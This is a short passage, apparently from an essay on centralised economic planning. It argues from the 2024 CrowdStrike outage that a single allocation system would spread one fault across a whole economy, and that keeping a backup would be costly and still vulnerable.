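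A single planning system would also spread its mistakes throughout the economy. In July 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, disabled about 8.5 million computers, stopping flights and hospital appointments in many countries. People can buy bread elsewhere when one private bakery's software fails, but if one program allocated flour to every bakery, the same fault could leave a country without bread for days, and everyone would know to blame the ruler. He could keep an independent second system and enough stocks to last until it took over. But he would have to pay for both every year, and an enemy would still need to disable only two systems to stop the economy.
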